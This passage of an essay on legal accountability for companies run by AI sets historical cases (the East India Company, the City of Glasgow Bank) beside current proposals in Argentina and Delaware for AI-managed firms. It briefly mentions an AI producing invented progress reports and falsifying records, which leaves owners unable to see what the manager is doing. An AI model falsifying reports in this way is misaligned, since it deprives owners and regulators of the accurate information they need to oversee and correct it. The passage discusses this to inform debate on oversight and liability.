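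In 1857 a mutiny in the company's army grew into a rebellion across northern India. The Government of India Act 1858 transferred the company's territories, army and powers to the Crown. The company continued to exist until 1874 but did little except pay dividends.

The kind of disaster that had discredited the company happened again after it was removed from government. Between 1876 and 1878, a famine under Crown rule killed millions of people in India while grain exports continued and the authorities held down spending on relief.

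### The City of Glasgow Bank, where directors went to prison

British courts did later imprison company directors. The City of Glasgow Bank closed in October 1878. *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* (Button, Knott and colleagues, 2015) calls it the largest commercial bank failure in the United Kingdom before the recent financial crisis. The bank's last balance sheet showed £1.6 million of capital, reserves and undistributed profits. According to the University of Glasgow, accountants who examined the books after the closure found the capital and reserves gone and estimated the shortfall at £5.19 million.

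The bank had also reported gold reserves that it did not have. Sceptical Scot (2020) explains that the fraud lasted so long because few directors took an interest in the bank's real position, and those who did soon lost their places to "men of straw". Staff who objected lost their jobs. People at every level of the bank could have refused or spoken up, but its managers replaced the ones who tried.

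A court in Edinburgh convicted seven men early in 1879 and, according to Archiseek's *1879*, sentenced them to between eight and eighteen months in prison. This fits Borthwick's account in *Financial Disaster* (1969), in which five of them left prison that autumn and the other two still had ten months to serve. The directors of another failed bank, the Royal British Bank, had gone to prison in 1858 for deceiving the public about its condition, but this did not deter the men in Glasgow.

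The shareholders suffered more than the directors did. They had unlimited liability, so the bank's creditors could pursue all their property. The depositors got their money back, but only 254 shareholders remained solvent, out of either 1,200 or 1,819 depending on the source. Unlimited liability had given the shareholders a strong reason to watch the managers, but the accounts they received were false.

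Their experience is a problem for Watson's proposal to hold shareholders liable for companies' wrongs, whether humans or AI run the board. This liability would help victims collect compensation, but it would improve a company's conduct only if the owners could find out what the managers were doing. Ratliff's trouble with invented progress reports suggests that owners of AI-managed companies may struggle to do so.

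Parliament responded by protecting owners. The Companies Act 1879 made it easier for banks to adopt limited liability and required those that did to have their accounts audited every year. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay (2024), in *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform*, ask why Parliament did not make insiders, who had information and power, liable for more than outsiders. Some people proposed this at the time but lost the argument. The lasting reform therefore relied on auditors and a new rule for shareholders, and did not increase managers' liability.

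### Which measures worked

The table sorts the main measures by whether they reached the managers or changed the company.

| Date | Measure | Aimed at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1721 | Confiscation of the South Sea directors' estates, and a ban from office | Managers | They lost about £1.67 million |
| 1721 | Distribution of South Sea stock and release of borrowers | Company | It gave up far more than the directors did, and survived |
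| 1772–1773 | Inquiry into Clive | Manager | No penalty |
| 1773 | Regulating Act | Mainly the company; also a ban on presents | New government for Bengal, soon divided |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act | Mainly the company; also a special court | Ministers gained control of policy; the court apparently went unused |
| 1787–1795 | Impeachment of Hastings | Manager | Acquittal, at ruinous cost to him |
| 1813 and 1833 | End of the trading monopolies | Company | It stopped trading |
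| 1858 | Transfer of power to the Crown | Company | It stopped governing |
| 1879 | Prosecution of the Glasgow bank's directors | Managers | Prison for eight or eighteen months |
| 1879 | Companies Act | Companies | Limited liability and audits for more banks |

Both attempts to punish a famous individual at the East India Company failed, and every lasting change in how the company behaved came from a statute or from officials empowered by one. The trials may still have frightened other officials or persuaded Parliament to pass the statutes.

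Historians disagree about what the trial of Hastings achieved. John Morley, a Liberal politician who published a life of Burke in 1879, thought the acquittal did not matter, because the trial had taught the British that Indians had rights and that their rulers owed them duties. Nicholas Dirks argues in *The Scandal of Empire* (2006) that the trial blamed the scandal of conquest on one man and so helped to make the empire respectable. Mithi Mukherjee, writing in 2005, sees the trial as a dispute between two ideas of empire, with Hastings standing for conquest and absolute power and Burke for a sovereignty that recognised the rights of the colonised.

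Morley's view implies that Hastings's trial made later officials behave better. Many probably did behave better, but Cornwallis was changing their incentives in the same years. He raised the pay of revenue collectors and enforced the ban on their private trade, which made an honest career worthwhile. Nobody can now separate the effect of his reforms from the effect of the trial.

Commons investigations of the East India Company very likely built support for the Regulating Act and Pitt's Act. Burgoyne's committee had spent a year publicising the company's abuses before Parliament passed the first, and further inquiries preceded the second. The trial of Hastings began too late to help pass either act. In 1793, with the trial in its sixth year, Parliament renewed the company's charter for another twenty years and left its monopoly largely intact.

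An inquiry relies on records and witnesses, so it can work even if the manager doesn't fear prison. An AI-managed company could leave fuller records than the East India Company did under Clive, but they would help only if somebody had the right to see them and the AI had not falsified them. The company would also lack a witness like Francis, who had a grudge and knew first-hand what had happened in the council.

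The statutes also worked through people. The Regulating Act put named officials in charge of Bengal, and the Board of Control changed the company's policy because officers in India generally obeyed the dispatches it approved. Both Acts gave decisions to different people and opened the company's papers to outsiders, rather than relying on the company's fear of losing money. A legislature could do the same to an AI-managed company only if it could replace the AI or change its instructions.

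### Did personal liability make the early companies succeed?

Matthan also credits the success of limited liability to managers' exposure, and the early history of the Dutch East India Company gives him some support. In *The formative years of the modern corporation* (2013), the historians Oscar Gelderblom, Abe de Jong and Joost Jonker show that, contrary to what earlier writers had assumed, the company's original design did not include limited liability for its managers. That came only after long experiments with ways to solve the company's financing problems, so managers had more at stake at the beginning than they did later. But the company responded to those problems by reducing managers' exposure, which is hard to reconcile with the view that exposure made it successful.

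That history also concerns liability for the company's debts, whereas Matthan's argument depends on managers having been liable for its misconduct. Britain had little law on this. Parliament had to invent a penalty for the South Sea directors after the event. Half a century later, the Commons found that Clive had taken £234,000 but declined to blame him. People who ran these companies faced personal ruin occasionally and unpredictably, usually after a crash had angered enough voters or politicians.

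Watson attributes the success of companies to their permanent capital, their independent boards and their ability to exist indefinitely, and doesn't mention managers' liability. The South Sea directors' fate fits her account reasonably well, since their company continued for more than a century without them. Matthan is more convincing when he says that executives today fear jail and disgrace. But he applies a modern system of directors' duties and criminal law to earlier companies, which mostly operated without one.

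### Milei's reply about delegated powers

In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026), his published answer to Harari, Milei objects that the chartered companies are the wrong comparison. The Dutch East India Company governed territory, used military force and made treaties under powers the state had delegated to it, so in his view the state "caused and allowed the abuse". He argues that an autonomous company would have no such powers, and that the law could seize its assets, hold it liable or dissolve it.

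He is right about the Dutch company, and this weakens Harari's example of Jayakarta, because a company without soldiers cannot burn down a port. The worst harm the English company did also depended on an army and the power to tax.

His account fits Bengal less well, because the company got the right to tax it from the Mughal emperor, not from the British state. The emperor granted that right in 1765, a year after the company's army had beaten his forces and allies. Parliament had allowed the company to keep soldiers, and the company used them to gain a power that nobody in London had planned to give it. Ministers then asked for a share of the revenue, and the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year from 1767, which gave the Treasury a reason to protect the company's revenues.

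A company can cause serious harm without sovereign powers. The City of Glasgow Bank ruined its shareholders with false accounts. The South Sea Company did have a monopoly and a privileged role in the public debt, but in 1720 its directors used rumour, easy credit and bribery, all of which an ordinary company with enough money could use.

Milei is right that the law could dissolve an autonomous company, but a government with that power may be slow to use it. Parliament could have abolished the East India Company at any time during the company's rule in Bengal, yet it took 93 years to end that rule. During much of that time the government depended on the company's money, and members of Parliament owned its shares. A government that invites in AI-managed companies for investment and tax revenue could become just as reluctant to close one.

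## The case that penalties on the company are enough

In his reply to Harari, published by the Office of the President of Argentina, Milei promises that autonomous companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. He argues that legal personality makes this possible because it gives a business its own assets, which victims can claim against. If AI-run businesses are riskier, as Harari believes, Milei thinks victims need that protection even more.

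He is right about compensation, because if an AI agent traded with no company behind it, its victims would have to search for whoever launched it. Whether an AI manager would mind losing the company's assets is a separate question. But equal penalties on the company don't include the personal ones that a manager like Ruth faces.

Petrin, an academic lawyer, also predicts in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) that AI may push the law towards holding the company as a whole to account, with managers' personal fault playing only a small part. Managers would answer mainly for whether they had set up proper systems and controls. He is describing companies that still have managers, so his prediction only partly supports Milei.

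John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller consider companies run by an algorithm, with no human managers. *Self-Driving Corporations?*, the European Corporate Governance Institute's summary of their essay, proposes that regulators assess the algorithm in advance. The company would be strictly liable for unlawful harm the algorithm caused, meaning that it would pay even if nobody was at fault. It would also have to carry insurance. As an alternative, Armour and Eidenmüller consider making shareholders pay any damages the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings.

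Milei's reply to Harari mentions neither insurance nor liability for shareholders. Petrin opposes strict liability for AI in general, because the risks vary so much between uses. He would also avoid giving AI systems legal personality, partly because the people behind them could use it to avoid liability. Milei wants to give legal personality to a company rather than to the AI itself, but a founder could use that company in the same way.

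### Finding someone at fault

Before a court can penalise a company, it has to decide that the company did something wrong. This is easy for some claims. Under the strict rules on defective products, Mill Lane's customer need only show that the bread was unsafe and injured her. Many offences, however, require knowledge or intent. A company has no mind, so courts usually attribute to it what its people knew and intended. If Ruth knows that the labels are wrong and sells the bread anyway, her knowledge counts as the bakery's. But if software has the same information and sells the bread, there may be no person whose knowledge the court can attribute to the bakery.

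The British offence of corporate manslaughter assumes that a company's senior managers are people. A company commits it only if the way its senior management ran things was a substantial part of the failure that caused a death, and the 2007 Act defines senior management as "persons" with significant roles. If the customer had died and software had been running the whole bakery, the prosecution might have had no senior management to blame.

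Mihailis Diamantis, the American law professor who has written most fully about this problem, warned in a 2019 post for Oxford Law Blogs that the gap in liability rewards companies for automating too soon. A company may be liable if an employee trades on inside information, but it may escape liability if an algorithm does so without anyone having intended it. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) describes how an assembly robot killed Wanda Holbrook at a car-parts plant in 2015. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to look for an earlier careless act that led to her death. Four years after the accident, none of the companies had settled.

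Diamantis's remedy, in *Employed Algorithms* (2022), is to treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gains substantial benefits from it. The company is then liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it. This would work well for a pricing program or a robot on an assembly line. It fits an AI chief executive less well, because somebody has to exercise the company's control. At Mill Lane the board controls Ruth, but Bayern's memberless company has no board, and the software controls the company.

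Petrin thinks real gaps are possible but rare. He expects courts to find that most harms happened because some company failed in designing, testing, choosing or supervising the system. He allows for two exceptions: unforeseeable harms that occurred although everyone took reasonable care, and offences that require knowledge or intent that no person or company had.

The cases so far mostly support him, because courts have examined what organisations did rather than whether the AI itself was at fault. A federal court in Florida held that Character Technologies and Google owed a duty of care over a chatbot that had allegedly led a child to suicide, and the parties later settled. A California court indicated that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, could be liable because employers had delegated hiring decisions to it. But these defendants were large companies whose staff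 had built or released the systems. A memberless company that bought its software ready-made might have nobody inside it who had been careless, though its victims could still try to sue the developer.

A legislature could close most of this gap by making an AI manager's acts and information count in law as the company's own acts and knowledge. Argentina would need a rule like this for Milei's promise of equal penalties to mean much for offences that require intent. But no change to the rules of fault can make a company pay more than it has.

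### When the fine is larger than the company

Suppose a company can gain £10 million by breaking the law, and the authorities catch one such breach in four. To cancel the gain, the penalty must be at least £40 million, because a quarter of £40 million is £10 million. But if the company owns only £15 million, a court can collect no more than that, whatever it orders the company to pay. The expected penalty is then at most a quarter of £15 million, or £3.75 million, which leaves the company with an expected gain of at least £6.25 million.

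| What the company can lose | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Result of a £10 million breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15 million | 1 in 4 | £3.75 million | It pays |
| £25 million, if the court also takes the gain | 1 in 4 | £6.25 million | It pays |
| £40 million | 1 in 4 | £10 million | It breaks even |
| £15 million | 2 in 3 | £10 million | It breaks even |

Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called this problem the "deterrence trap". In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the risk of being caught is 8%, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company could pay. Paying in instalments would not help much, since banks are reluctant to lend to a company that has just been convicted.

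Coffee thought the trap would often matter, because many corporate crimes are easy to hide. People who buy a toxic product, for example, may never learn what made them ill. He thought price-fixing, which economists often used as an example, was misleading because a cartel needs many companies to keep the secret and a new competitor can break it up.

The state can threaten individuals with prison when they can't pay a larger fine. Suppose the manager of the £15 million company would get a £300,000 bonus from the breach but would give up £2 million to stay out of prison. If everyone the authorities catch goes to prison, a one-in-four risk is as bad for her as losing £500,000, so she refuses, however much the company owns. If software replaces her, the expected loss is again £3.75 million. The owners' potential losses add little deterrence because, as Coffee points out in *Crime and the Corporation*,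 limited liability always caps what shareholders can lose.

The last row of the table suggests that better detection could deter companies without prison or more capital. If regulators caught more than two breaches in three, even the £15 million company would lose by breaking the law. Regulators with live access to an AI manager's records might catch that many for some offences, but not for those that leave no trace in the records.

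### Why economists want to punish both

Even when a company can pay a fine, the fine may not change what its managers do. Coffee describes a middle manager who has a 40% chance of being caught if he breaks the law and a 50% chance of being fired for missing a profit target if he obeys it. The company should expect to lose from the crime, but he may commit it to save his job.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, consider a similar problem, in which an employee might cause a $500,000 accident. Taking care costs him the equivalent of $2,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. This is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. But although the firm is liable for the full $500,000, the most it can do to him after an accident is withhold his pay of about $32,000. Taking care reduces his own expected loss by only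 3% of that, or about $970, so he doesn't take care.

Polinsky and Shavell then add a state fine of $100,000 on the employee. He now has about $133,000 at stake, including his pay. Taking care reduces his expected loss by $4,000, which is more than the care costs him. The firm gains too, even though it must pay him slightly more for risking a fine. If the court subtracts the employee's fine from the firm's damages, the firm's total cost falls from $50,000 to $37,000 for each unit it makes. If the employee could not pay a large enough fine, Polinsky and Shavell would add prison, provided it did not cost society too much.

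This example gives the best argument for Milei's position, although it is about people. The fine on the employee is necessary only because he and the firm want different things. A firm that uses software that does what it is told can spend the $2,000 itself and save $15,000 in damages. The software also has no job to protect, which removes Coffee's problem of the middle manager who commits crimes to keep his.

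Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, find that simply making a company pay for all the harm it does is most plausible when its agents share its interests or do as they are told. An AI manager that reliably follows instructions might meet that condition better than Ruth does. The company must also be able to pay. If Polinsky and Shavell's firm owned only $50,000, taking care would save it 3% of that, or $1,500, so it would not spend the $2,000 that care costs.

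Unlike Milei, Arlen and Kraakman start their analysis of human-run companies with penalties on individuals. They argue that these penalties would be enough if everyone were rational and rich enough to pay for the harm they did. Company liability is necessary mainly because employees cannot pay and because investigating them is expensive for the state. A company can often discover misconduct more cheaply than the state can, make it harder to commit, and discipline the people responsible.

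But a company that must pay for every offence it uncovers has a reason not to look. Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a high penalty, with a reduction for companies that monitor their staff and report offences. A legislature could offer owners the same reduction for monitoring an AI manager. Even after the reduction, the company would owe the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm in the earlier example equals the £10 million gain, the small company would again owe £40 million, which it still can't pay.

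They don't regard prison as a complete answer either, because it is expensive, courts must keep the longest sentences for the worst crimes, and a long sentence for a minor offence seems unjust even if few offenders are caught. Coffee would prosecute the company and the individuals together. The same evidence can often be used against both, and each defendant has a reason to give evidence against the others, much as Blunt informed on the South Sea Company.

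Coffee also worries that heavy fines hurt innocent people. When a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing the Enron investigation, the firm collapsed and its roughly 28,000 American staff had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Hamdani and Klement argue that ruinous penalties can even weaken the incentive to watch for misconduct inside professional firms. If an autonomous company had no staff, a court could impose the heaviest possible fine without putting thousands of people out of work, though the company's customers and lenders would still suffer.

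In a post on Compliance & Enforcement, Diamantis argues that fines have influenced companies less than hoped, and proposes replacing them with compulsory reform. For an AI-managed company, reform would mean changing the software or its instructions, as Parliament changed who could give orders in Bengal.

### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

Economists were studying judgment-proof companies long before anyone proposed an AI manager. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models the accidents that such companies and individuals cause, and shows that they have too little reason to take care.

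Pat Akey and Ian Appel found the same effect in practice in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution controls. Those subsidiaries had human managers who could still be prosecuted for environmental crimes, but personal penalties evidently did not make up for the parent companies' weaker liability.

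A minimum capital rule is a direct remedy. If the company in the £10 million example had to keep £40 million within a court's reach, it would gain nothing by the breach. The 2026 Delaware draft bill includes a capital rule. But requiring £40 million would shut out most small businesses, and a company in trouble may have lost its capital by the time its victims sue.

Compulsory insurance ties up less money, because the company pays a premium and the insurer covers the damages. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that its effect depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful a company is. If it can, it can charge careless companies more, which gives them a reason to improve. If it cannot, the company pays the same premium however it behaves and may take even less care than before. Armour and Eidenmüller's advance assessment of the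 algorithm could give insurers something to base a price on.

Texas offers evidence that such rules can work. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examined the state's decision to make oil and gas producers post bonds against the cost of environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market almost at once. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply afterwards. Shavell warns that such requirements can also exclude firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reply that when care affects the size of an accident but not its likelihood, it can be best to ban anyone who cannot pay.

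Insurance does much less about deliberate lawbreaking. Liability policies commonly exclude intentional wrongdoing, and many legal systems do not let a company insure against criminal fines. If they did, the fines would deter even less. Compulsory cover would therefore help the customer accidentally injured by Mill Lane's bread, but it would not stop a company from committing a calculated £10 million breach.

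### Shell companies, successors and disasters

A founder can also keep a company poor on purpose. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided by New York's highest court in 1966, a pedestrian who had been run over by a taxi alleged that its owner ran ten companies with two cabs each, and that each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. The court held that thin funding and inadequate insurance alone were not enough to make the owner pay. It said that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. LoPucki's point about copying makes this arrangement more worrying, because if one program can manage a thousand companies, splitting a business into a thousand poor companies costs little more than the registration fees.

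Capital and insurance rules would deal with this if the minimum applied to every company separately. They would do less about a business that sheds its liabilities by moving to a new company. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets does not usually take on its liabilities, although courts make exceptions for fraud and for buyers that merely continue the old business. British law targets the people involved. Directors of a company that has gone into insolvent liquidation generally may not run another business under the same or a similar name for five years, and those who do can go to prison or become personally liable for the new company's debts. Such a rule has no effect on an AI manager unless there is a legal way to identify the same software at work in both companies.

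Courts can sometimes defeat such schemes without punishing anyone. Johnson & Johnson put its liabilities for talc products into a new subsidiary in 2021, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy within days. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because the parent had promised to fund the subsidiary, so it was not in financial distress. The ruling helped the claimants because the subsidiary had a rich parent, and it would have helped them much less if the money had already gone to another shell company.

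Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to cover. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. No comparable pool exists for AI-managed companies, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

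Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would pay for the danger while it still had money. This works only if a warning accident comes first and the company can afford the extra damages. For harms that come without warning, the advance assessment that Armour and Eidenmüller propose is more useful than any penalty, because it can stop the company from starting.

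### Loss of customers' and investors' trust

A company can also lose its reputation, which sometimes costs it far more than the fine. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for false accounts. They estimated that lost reputation, through lower sales and more expensive financing, cost the companies more than seven and a half times as much as all the legal penalties combined.

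Reputation helps deter breaches because it adds to what a company can lose. Suppose the £15 million company also has a reputation worth £30 million in future business. It now has £45 million at stake, and a quarter of that is £11.25 million, so the £10 million breach no longer pays. This works without a human manager, provided that whoever or whatever sets the company's policy takes future sales into account.

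The size of the reputational loss depends on who gets hurt. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that British financial firms suffered reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine. The losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not misconduct that harmed outsiders. In 2005, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found much the same for pollution. Polluters lost about as much market value as the legal penalties would cost them, with little sign of a further loss from reputation.

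Mill Lane would therefore lose trade if it poisoned its customers, but perhaps not if it poured waste into a river miles away. These studies also covered companies with traded shares and established names. A company that software sets up for a single profitable breach has no reputation to lose, and its successor can start with a clean record.

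## The case for keeping a named human answerable

A shell company has no reputation to lose, but the person who signs its papers may fear going to prison or losing a career or savings. Many people therefore accept the idea of an AI manager only if the law holds a named human responsible for what the company does. Harari takes this view, and Werbach gives a legal reason for it in *Agents, Inc*. He argues that the law can work only if there is some way to identify the responsible actors, and that this is missing when AI agents act.

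The threat of prison helps prevent a company from breaking the law only if the person threatened has the power to stop it. A legislature can easily require a name on a form, but ensuring that the person named has that power is harder.

### Rules that directors must be people

Neither Delaware nor British law allows a board made up only of software. Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Britain's Companies Act 2006 is looser, requiring at least one human director and letting other companies fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but ministers had still not brought it into force ten years later.

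Delaware has no such rule for LLCs, whose managers can be other entities. This is one reason Bayern based his argument on LLCs. Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, thought an AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. That objection doesn't apply to Bayern's argument, in which a human starts the company and then leaves.

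Even where the law requires a human director, that person may do nothing. Andrew Edwards, who reviewed the Channel Islands' financial rules for the British government in 1998, estimated that Sark's residents, who numbered about 575, held around 15,000 directorships. Three of them appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Many of these directors simply sold the use of their names.

Under British law, a person whose instructions a company's directors usually follow is a "shadow director" and owes many of the same duties as they do. The rule can apply to an owner who hides behind a nominee on Sark, but not to an AI that instructs the directors, because a shadow director has to be a person.

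### Officers who answer for what they failed to prevent

American food and drug law is stricter on executives. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent an offence and did not, even if she knew nothing about it. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* in 1943. Joseph Dotterweich managed a company that repackaged drugs, and some of its shipments were mislabelled or too weak. The jury convicted him although it could not agree whether the company was guilty, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four.

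*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger business. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the Baltimore warehouse still had rats in 1972. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, partly because the earlier problem in Philadelphia had given him reason to doubt the people he relied on.

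The doctrine suits AI management because the prosecution doesn't have to prove what anyone knew. If Mill Lane were an American bakery and its AI sold bread with undeclared nuts, Ruth could not defend herself by saying she never saw the label. But the court in *Park* also accepted that an officer who was powerless to prevent the offence is not guilty. An owner could hire somebody only to be the named manager and give her no authority to switch the AI off. She would then have a good defence, and the prosecution would have nobody else to charge.

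Penalties under the doctrine have mostly been light. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, whose eggs caused a national salmonella outbreak in 2010, received three months in prison each, and an appeals court upheld the sentences two to one in 2016. Judges are reluctant to impose long sentences on people who did not know about the offence. Prosecutors use the doctrine so rarely that researchers have little evidence on whether it makes food or drugs safer.

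### Signatures on the accounts

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial on this charge. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. If an AI had prepared the accounts, an executive would find it even easier to say she did not know they were false.

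Studies of the Act have found modest effects. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found that share prices hardly reacted when American chief executives first certified their accounts in 2002. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Act, but made up for it by changing business decisions, such as cutting research to reach a profit target. The Act changed many other rules at the same time, so it is unclear whether certification caused either change.

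### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

The most promising model for AI management comes from British banking. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager needs a regulator's approval. A written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

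The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how a manager can be held answerable for technology that others built. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and for weeks many customers could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. The regulator asked whether he had supervised the supplier properly. It did not expect him to have read the faulty software, which others had written. A regulator could ask the same question about someone who supervises an AI manager.

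In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell a regulator that its rules work. Fines like Abarca's have been rare, so if the regime has improved conduct, it has probably done so mainly by making clear to managers in advance what they would answer for.

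### Argentina's automated company

Under a bill in Argentina, an automated company ("sociedad automatizada") could operate without employees but would need a human administrator to oversee it, the broadcaster CNA reported on 3 July 2026. Milei's announcement of "non-human corporations" had suggested that no human would be needed. The bill would also let a company's administrators use AI to make decisions, but they would remain responsible for supervising the outcome. If an AI system caused damage, the company would be liable. Congress had not yet passed the bill, which is part of a wider reform of company law.

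Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, plays down its novelty and compares the automated company to supermarkets without cashiers. The comparison is fair for a company that has replaced its staff, but an AI that picks the suppliers and sets the prices has replaced the manager as well. The administrator would then be the only human in the company, with no staff to warn her when something goes wrong.

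Argentina's existing companies law makes administrators personally liable, without limit, for damage they cause by failing to act with the diligence of a good businessman. If the reform keeps that standard and courts apply it to the supervision of AI, the administrator will have a strong reason to supervise carefully. Much depends on how courts think a diligent person would supervise a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

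The bill could do more to connect an AI agent to the company behind it. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, told CNA that it might require AI agents to carry a digital ID when they deal with people and companies. The bill already requires decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote with digital tokens, to identify and register the people who use the tokens. Organisations that prefer anonymity can stay outside the law, but they would give up its benefits. A similar exchange could work for AI-managed companies, because a founder who wants limited liability has a reason to agree to keep a human answerable.

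### What Delaware's draft requires

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company "without routine human supervision or intervention". A single member, the equivalent of an owner, would sit above the agent. AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee of officials, lawyers and technologists can exempt participants from some state rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last at most 24 months.

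Under the draft, the AI must keep a signed record of every action it takes, and the member must keep all the AIC's business records about the test, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after its participation ends. State officials can audit these records on request. The member must report adverse events promptly and swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent. Officials can suspend the test at once and order the AIC dissolved if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the member is breaking the law or is about to. These rules would give Delaware more access to an AIC's decisions than Parliament ever had to the East India Company's, though the public would not see the records.

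A little-noticed restriction in the draft allows an AIC to test its business only with a "counterparty". The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell flour to a bakery but not bread to an individual. The AIC's activities could still harm individuals.

The draft also addresses how to prove fault in a company that has no human mind. It presumes that the AI and the AIC know any fact that the AI holds or can work out, and that the AI intended its acts and the consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. If Mill Lane were an AIC and its AI had data showing that the labels were wrong, a court would presume that the bakery knew.

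Membership alone does not make the member liable for the AIC's debts. If the AIC had adequate capital at the time, a victim also cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was only the member's instrument or agent. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allowed the AIC to do business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Wilful" here includes cases where the member should have known that the conduct was of a kind the law prohibits.

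"Adequate capital" means, among other things, that the AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by at least a minimum amount, which the secretary of state would set. The member must add money whenever the AIC falls short, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $1 million, the AIC has assets of $1.5 million and no debts, and a court then awards a victim $3 million. The AIC would now need at least $4 million in assets, so the member would have to add at least $2.5 million. On this reading, the member would pay most of the award, although another section says that the AIC's debts are its own. A court would have to decide which provision prevails.

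### Whether any human has to answer for an AIC

As long as AICs exist only in the sandbox, the member cannot be a human being when the company starts, because the sandbox rules require the applicant to be an entity and to serve as the member itself. The sponsors describe the member as "a person or an entity", and the chapter on AICs allows an individual to be one, but that chapter is subject to the sandbox rules. The table shows where else the draft might put an answerable human.

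| Role | Must it be a human? | What the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | No, it is an AI agent | Nothing personally; the AIC is liable |
| Member | No, and in the sandbox it must be an entity | Missing capital, fraud, wilful violations and business outside the stated purpose |
| Member representative | Yes | Nothing the AIC does, though the representative accepts the authority of Delaware's courts |
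| Contact for the committee | Yes | No liability specified |
| Signer of official filings | Not always | Information the signer knows to be false |
| Registered agent, who receives legal papers | No, but it must have a human officer at its office | Its own conduct; a court can bar it from the role |

Several humans would have their names on file, but the draft makes none of them responsible for what the AIC does. General criminal law still applies, so a person who used an AIC to commit fraud could go to prison. But prosecutors would have to prove that person's own part in the fraud, the difficulty LoPucki foresaw with founders who give up control.

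If the member is a corporation, there are people further up the chain of ownership, because its directors must be human. But they are hard to hold liable. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* quotes the Delaware court's test, which makes directors liable for poor oversight only after "a sustained or systematic failure", a standard the court itself called a high bar. *AI In The C-Suite* describes the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted in the company's interests and do not review their business decisions. A board that chose a reputable AI system and then received regular reports on it would probably avoid liability.

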